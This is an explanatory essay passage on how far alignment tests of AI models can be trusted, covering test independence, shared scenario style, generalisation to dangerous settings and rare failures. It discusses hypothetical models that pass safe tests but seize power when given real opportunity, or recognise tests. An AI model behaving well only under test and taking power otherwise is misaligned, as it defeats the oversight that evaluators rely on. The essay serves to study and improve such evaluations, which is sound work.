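Several tests provide much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others under each hypothesis. With many bad examples in the corpus, five independent successes would multiply the odds by 3.17⁵, or about 318, and raise the probability of R from 50% to 99.7%.

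Now suppose that the same language model wrote all five test scenarios. They are set in a hospital, a bank, a shipyard, a school and a newspaper, but their shared style may resemble the tested model's safety training. Under L, let there be a 0.2 chance that this style triggers good behaviour, in which case the model has a 0.95 chance of passing each test. Otherwise its chance is 0.1375. Its overall chance of passing any one test is still 0.3.

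The chance that it passes all five is now about 0.155, almost entirely because of the shared style. A robustly good model passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774, so the ratio is 5, not 318, and R reaches only 83%. Adding another hundred scenarios from the same writer wouldn't help, because the ratio can never exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5.

Changing the surface of a test may leave such a link in place. Rada and Lisý's number game and river story looked quite different, but models often recognised tic-tac-toe in both. The common feature could also be something no person would notice, such as a typical length or the order in which the emails arrive.

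If several tests are suspected of sharing a style that affects their results, people can rewrite some of the scenarios in a different style while keeping the same choices and stakes. If results change together when only the style changes, the tests shared that influence. This is more informative than checking whether models that pass one test also tend to pass the others, since robustly good models would pass them all too. Using several writers, formats and kinds of temptation also makes it less likely that one unnoticed feature explains every success.

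### From safe settings to dangerous ones

The final step of the argument applies evidence from settings that researchers can safely test to settings that they can't. Carlsmith describes a case where this kind of inference works. Throughout its training, an AI could press a button that would give it extra computing power and help with almost any task, but developers train it not to. The AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but its behaviour in training is evidence that it won't press the button when it meets one.

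Developers can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then check whether the AI still leaves the button alone when it meets them. If it does, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to misbehave with Dolphins fans. The example includes a strong incentive to misbehave, so the test can work even when the bad behaviour isn't arbitrary.

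It works because moving from Jets fans to Dolphins fans is the same kind of change as the ones already tested. A real opportunity to take power may be a different kind of change. Carlsmith mentions that power might corrupt an AI, that new options might expose weaknesses in its training, or that further reflection might lead it to strange conclusions. Researchers can study mild versions of each, but these may lack the features that make the real cases dangerous.

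Suppose there is a third hypothesis besides R and L, that the model behaves well in every safe setting but not when it has real power. Suppose also that L has a prior probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. After one success in a setting with many bad examples, L falls to 24% and the other two rise to 38% each. With enough independent successes, L approaches zero, but the other two only approach 50% each, because success in any safe test is equally likely under both. Only a different kind of evidence could distinguish them, such as a better understanding of the model's internal workings.

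Evidence can also fail to carry over between much less dramatic settings. *Stated values, revealed habits* criticises tests that use a model's answers to short ethical dilemmas to predict what it will do in long autonomous tasks. Research has found a gap between people's stated preferences and those their choices reveal, so the method would be doubtful even with human subjects. A model that discusses animal welfare when asked about it may still ignore it when ordering food for a conference.

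The dangerous change may also be one that no test included. *Broadening the training set for alignment* imagines an otherwise flawless AI that notices that humans are a tiny fraction of the beings it could help or harm. Even many tests with new jobs, names and tools might never raise the question of whose interests count. The essay recommends varying both the incidental details of training scenarios and the kinds of decision they contain.

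A test can miss rare failures even if the settings don't change. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing. Ten million tasks in use would produce about a hundred disasters. Carlsmith includes this among the ways that good behaviour might not carry over, although it can happen when the tasks in use come from the same distribution as the test.

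*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a model's behaviour to estimate a probability distribution over the objectives the model might have. It narrows the distribution with successive rounds of evidence and flags out-of-distribution prompts where the estimate is unreliable. It tests this method on a model trained to avoid toxic language. Such warnings can help, but they depend on a measure of how far a prompt is from familiar ones, and a prompt that offers a real chance to take power might look ordinary and go unflagged.

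Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the strange drives behind a model's good behaviour will lead to catastrophe once it becomes powerful enough. Carlsmith shares some of their worry but thinks they are too confident. An image classifier can be reliable on new photographs even though it judges some of them in ways no person would, and an AI with strange motives might refuse to seize power for equally strange reasons. Carlsmith also argues that current models already behave fairly well in settings at least somewhat unlike their training. This is reassuring only to the extent that the dangerous settings resemble those in the respects that matter.

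Developers can make the final step smaller by changing an AI's abilities and its options at different times. Carlsmith gives the example of a kind, honest person who gets the chance to kill you and take your money. That person's behaviour is harder to predict if you first give them a drug that greatly increases their intelligence, because the person has changed as well as the opportunity. He therefore recommends that developers increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, test the stronger version thoroughly, and only then give it more power.
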